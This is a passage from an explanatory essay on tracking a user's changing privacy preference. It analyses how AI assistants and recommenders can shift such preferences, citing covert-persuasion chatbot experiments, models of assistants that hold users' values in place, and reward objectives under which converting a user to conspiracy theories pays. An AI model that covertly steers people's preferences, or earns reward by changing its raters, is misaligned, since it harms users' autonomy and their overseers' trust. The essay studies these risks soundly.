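n > (σ/μ)² + 6

With μ = 0.5, the estimated trend starts to help after 22 answers. If the true trend is 0.25, it takes 70. The table shows the typical error when forecasting Ana's true score a year ahead:

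| Forecasting model | If she has no trend | If her trend is 0.5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Trend estimated from 24 answers | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Trend estimated from 60 answers | 8.6 | 8.6 |

After two years, adding a trend risks a large loss for the observer and offers almost no gain. After five years, the gain is larger than the possible loss.

Other people's answers can reveal a trend sooner. If 1,000 people like Ana answer twice, a year apart, their average change has a typical error of 0.35 points, so a shared trend of 6 points a year would be obvious. But like a pooled σ², a shared trend is only an average, and it will be zero if half the people are moving up and half are moving down at the same rate.

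To test a trend, the observer can estimate it from answers up to some date and then check whether it predicts later answers better than the random walk does, preferably using data from many people. Even a trend that passes this test shouldn't be extended indefinitely. At half a point a month, Ana's score would rise by 60 points in ten years, but the questionnaire's scale stops at 20. Forecasters commonly shrink the predicted monthly step a little for each month further ahead, so that the forecast levels off.

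## Change caused by the system that follows the preference

The random walk treats each step in Ana's preference as independent of everything that came before, including what an assistant showed her last month. But an assistant that recommends apps, phrases the options and answers her questions about privacy may change the very preference it is tracking.

### A nudge hidden among random steps

Suppose an assistant's recommendations lower Ana's score by an average of 0.3 points a month. Over two years, they lower it by an average of 7.2 points, from +5 to −2.2, and raise the chance that she prefers convenience from 30% to 59%. Her record can't show this effect, even without response noise, because chance alone would typically move her score 9.8 points in that time.

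The nudge is much easier to see in a group. If 100 people follow independent random walks and an observer measures their scores exactly, the random part of their average change is typically 9.8/√100, or 0.98 points. The nudge's shift of 7.2 points is more than seven times as large. If each person's answers at the start and end are as noisy as Ana's, the shift is still 5.6 standard errors.

This assumes that nothing else moved all 100 people in the same direction, as a reassuring news story might. To rule that out, the observer needs a second group, chosen at random, that uses the assistant without the nudge. With 100 people in each group and noisy answers, the difference between the groups is about 3.9 standard errors.

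Comparing averages fails to show the assistant's influence if it pushes half the people towards privacy and half towards convenience. The average change is then zero, but the variance of the changes rises from 96 to 148. An observer who fitted a random walk would estimate σ² as 6.2 instead of 4 and conclude that these people were naturally changeable. The observer can recover the 7.2-point effect only by knowing which way the assistant pushed each person and counting a change in that direction as positive.

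### How recommendations can change tastes

Some recommender models let tastes follow a random walk that recommendations don't affect. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, proposed replacing this with effects that psychologists had already studied. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them often. In their model, every recommendation moves the preference a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the recommended item:

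change in preference = γ × (item − preference)

If γ is 0.1 and the assistant keeps recommending an app that suits someone with a score of −15, Ana's score falls from +5 to +3, then to +1.2, and is below zero after the third recommendation. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

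A second effect is operant conditioning, in which people move towards things that turned out better than they expected and away from things that turned out worse. The third, hedonic adaptation, returns the preference to a baseline whatever the system recommends, and has the same equation as mean reversion. If Ana has such a baseline and keeps 90% of her distance from it each month, the total effect of a nudge of 0.3 points a month levels off at 3 points and fades once the nudge stops. If she follows a random walk instead, the effect accumulates for as long as the nudge continues and never fades.

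Curmei and colleagues also simulated a recommender that suggested only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. For users with fixed tastes, it did worse than a standard method. For users subject to mere exposure, it did better on average rating and variety, because it kept their tastes moving. A company that judged its recommender by those two measures would therefore have chosen the one designed to change users' tastes.

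### What experiments have found

The closest real counterpart to Ana's nudge is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. One version covertly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Because the researchers knew which way the chatbot was pushing each person, they could count movement in that direction as positive.

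After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved people by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, though the researchers measured this immediately afterwards. The covert version had few chances to work, because 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one.

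This is good evidence against large effects from covert persuasion on a subject that people rarely discuss, but it doesn't rule out a nudge like Ana's. If privacy scores have a standard deviation of 10 across people, 0.3 points a month comes to about 0.055 standard deviations in eight weeks, which is below the upper limit of the experiment's 95% confidence interval, 0.069. An assistant that manages Ana's privacy settings would also have many more chances to influence her views on privacy.

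It is harder to say whether such effects last. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10. If changes lasted as they do in a random walk, the whole effect should have remained.

Repeated use can also change how much people want the system itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal activity to make it act more or less like a friend to the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference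 had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the friendlier versions made people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect a month later among people who had only one conversation.

A system can change people's preferences even if they didn't choose to use it. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI only when the talk turned personal.

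These findings undermine the usual reading of a person's choices as evidence of what they want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. The Kalman filter would count that request as new evidence about what the user independently wants. Asking people directly can have a similar problem. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of up to ten minutes with a language model temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control with no conversation. If an assistant asks Ana about her values at the end of a long chat, the chat may have partly shaped her answer.

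### An assistant that holds people in place

An assistant can also influence people by making them change less. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn their values by exponential smoothing, the method that suits a random walk observed with noise. Each assistant also pulls its user towards its own estimate of the user's values, because its advice reflects that estimate. For Ana, with a random monthly step η, this becomes

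new estimate = estimate + λ(score − estimate)

new score = score + α(estimate − score) + η

Suppose λ and α are both 0.1, as in the paper's standard settings, and Ana's score rises 2 points in one step. The assistant's estimate then rises towards her score while her score falls back towards the estimate at the same speed, so they meet halfway and only 1 point of the rise lasts. In general, the share that lasts is λ/(α + λ).

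Halving the lasting part of each step cuts the long-run step variance from 4 to 1. Over ten years, Ana's typical change falls from 22 points to between 11 and 12. An observer who didn't know about the pull would conclude that her preference was naturally steady. If the assistant works from noisy answers, it also turns a little of the noise into real change by pulling her towards its mistaken estimates.

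In the full model, circumstances change too, and people gradually learn which values suit them. If circumstances move steadily in one direction and people close a fraction w of the gap each step, a user's values fall behind by

(α + λ)/(λw) steps' worth of change

With the standard settings and w = 0.05, that is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. The gap between the user's values and the assistant's estimate is 1/λ, or 10 steps' worth, however strong the pull is. In the model, people stop using an assistant only if that gap becomes too large, so a stronger pull gives them no extra reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

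They also show that the slowdown can spread to society. If institutions adjust to people's values as quickly as people adjust to institutions, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. An assistant with the standard settings reduces that fraction to a third.

The harm follows largely from assuming that an assistant always pulls people towards their past and that adapting to circumstances is good for them. An assistant that introduced Ana to unfamiliar arguments might speed up her changes instead. The proposed remedy is for the assistant to weaken its pull and learn faster whenever the user's values fit the circumstances badly. To do this, it would have to know which values fit, and people often disagree about that. Faster learning on its own would help, but with answers as noisy as Ana's, it would also make the estimate follow the noise.

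### When changing the person pays

These systems can change people without aiming to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system is built to satisfy preferences that its own actions can change. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their version, actions can also change θ, which here stands for everything about the person that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score well under one θ and terribly under another.

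Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he scores seeing one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the system does nothing, which he scores at 0, he returns to his natural state. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten rounds. If Bob scores each round as it happens, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = +800. The same ten rounds total −1,000 under his original preferences and +1,000 under his final ones. The system therefore needs a rule for choosing which preferences to satisfy, and the scores don't provide one. Many people would approve of the same influence if the −100 were a lazy man's dislike of exercise and the +100 his later enjoyment of it.

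Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers:

| What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward: each moment scored by the person at that moment | Converting Bob pays from the third round on |
| Final reward: everything scored by the person at the end | Converting Bob pays even if there is only one round |
| Initial reward: everything scored by the person at the start | Locks people in: if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
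| Natural shifts reward: scored by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those preferences, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward: real-time reward, but preferences must evolve as they would have without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward: only the next moment counts | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
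| Privileged reward: scored by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose that set, and the system can still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD: no reachable version of the person may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

ParetoUD also requires that no other policy it allows is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest. In Bob's case it rules out conspiracies because his natural self objects, but it would rule out the exercise programme for the same reason.

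An assistant that maximises a person's initial reward can still have an incentive to change them, even though their later preferences don't count. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. But once he lives as a poet he hates it, and values it at −10 per time step. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

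Some of these objectives resemble the ones used to train existing systems. Maximising clicks over time, as some recommenders are trained to do, is close to maximising real-time reward. Training language models on people's ratings of finished responses is closer to maximising final reward, because a flattering response can sway the rater before they rate it.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that looks only two rounds ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but clickbait brings reward immediately and loses trust only later, so planning further ahead helps in that case. With real-time reward, planning very far ahead makes even slow influence worthwhile. If an assistant would gain 1 more point a month by serving Ana once she prefers convenience, and would lose 20 points by changing her preference, it would make up the loss after 20 months.

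Several of the eight objectives require a forecast of how preferences would have changed without the system. A random walk can provide this forecast, but σ² must then be estimated from people who don't use the assistant. Their scores would also have to show whether preferences follow a trend without it. Otherwise, the assistant's designers might mistake such a trend for its influence, or use a supposed trend to excuse that influence.

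### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD is so cautious it would often recommend inaction. The paper treats influence as unavoidable and proposes to limit it. A system would try to improve a person's well-being under five constraints: it shouldn't set their short-term wants against their deeper values, bring about a course of events they later reject, move their preferences too far, worsen their factual errors, or close off their options when it is unsure what they want.

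The paper limits how far preferences may move by comparing the person's expected preference under the system with the expected preference under a baseline. The gap between them must stay below one limit at each time, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay below another. With Ana's nudge, the gap is 0.3 points after one month and 7.2 after twenty-four, and the sum is 90. The paper describes the first limit as a cap on the speed of change, but the formula caps the total gap at any moment. If that limit were 1 point, the nudge would exceed it in the fourth month.

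The test compares only expected preferences, so it misses some kinds of influence. An assistant that halves the lasting part of Ana's steps leaves her expected score at +5, the same as without it, so the test finds no influence. It would also miss an assistant equally likely to push her score up or down. Carroll and colleagues' definition counts both as influence because it compares the whole range of paths a preference might take.

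Choosing the baseline is also difficult, because it already involves deciding which changes are good. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, and accepts that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence. The paper leaves open both the choice of baseline and the sizes of the limits.

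### Which preference to follow

The difficulties Carroll and colleagues describe remain even if the system knows exactly what a person wants and how that will change. Similarly, an observer who knew Ana's σ² and present score would know where her preference may go, but not whether her assistant should follow its latest value. Suppose Ana's score was +5 two years ago, when she told her assistant never to share her location. Her score is now −3, and she asks the assistant to share her location.

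The assistant has reason to follow her latest preference because she will live with the result and may have learned something since she gave the instruction. Overruling her would also treat an adult as unable to change her mind. But if the assistant moved her from +5 to −3, following the latest preference rewards it for doing so. Letting the person decide was valuable in the off-switch game, but it is a weaker safeguard when the machine can influence her decision.

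One reason to follow Ana's earlier preference is that this assistant had not yet influenced it. The reasons for following it are especially strong if she meant it to bind her later self. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. But following an earlier preference can trap people. As Tomašev and colleagues note, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform what a person values, and an assistant that follows the old values could keep people from having such experiences. The earlier preference also had causes, such as advertising, and being older doesn't make it more authentic.

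Averaging a person's preferences over time avoids basing a decision on a single moment. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a choice should reflect a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the result may suit none of the person's selves. Partly sharing Ana's location, for example, could be useless to the Ana who wants convenience and still alarm the one who wanted privacy. In a random walk, the expected future score is also the same as the present score, so including future selves only gives the present more weight. With equal weights on a past score of +5, a present score of −3 and an expected future score of −3, the average is −0.3, compared with +1 for past and present alone.

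The Kalman filter also averages Ana's old and new answers, but it uses the old ones only as evidence of what she wants now, not as preferences to satisfy in their own right.

The fourth candidate is the preference Ana endorses on reflection. This makes it possible to separate what Keswani and colleagues call legitimate changes from arbitrary ones by asking how each change came about. If Ana now shares her location because she has read about the risks and found them small, she will probably stand by the change, but she may not if she learns that her assistant showed her only reassuring articles.

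*PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, asked whether it still represented their preferences, and let them edit it. Of these people, 92% said yes. This suggests considerable stability, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and a general description can stay accurate even if many particular choices change.

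A system can also influence a person's reflection. *Constructive Alignment* uses the person's final preferences to evaluate the whole course of events, so a system could pass this test by making the person approve of what it had done. The limit on influence is partly meant to prevent this. Even without manipulation, careful reflection might lead Ana to reject the change at +5 but welcome it at −3.

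Still, for choices that matter, reflection is a better guide than the other three, provided the assistant doesn't control it. Ana could record her reasons when she first gives an instruction. Before the assistant drops the instruction, someone else could show her those reasons, along with what the assistant has recommended since and how the preferences of people who don't use the assistant have changed. If she still wants to share her location, the assistant has good grounds to share it. For small, reversible choices this would be too much trouble, and her latest preference is usually good enough.
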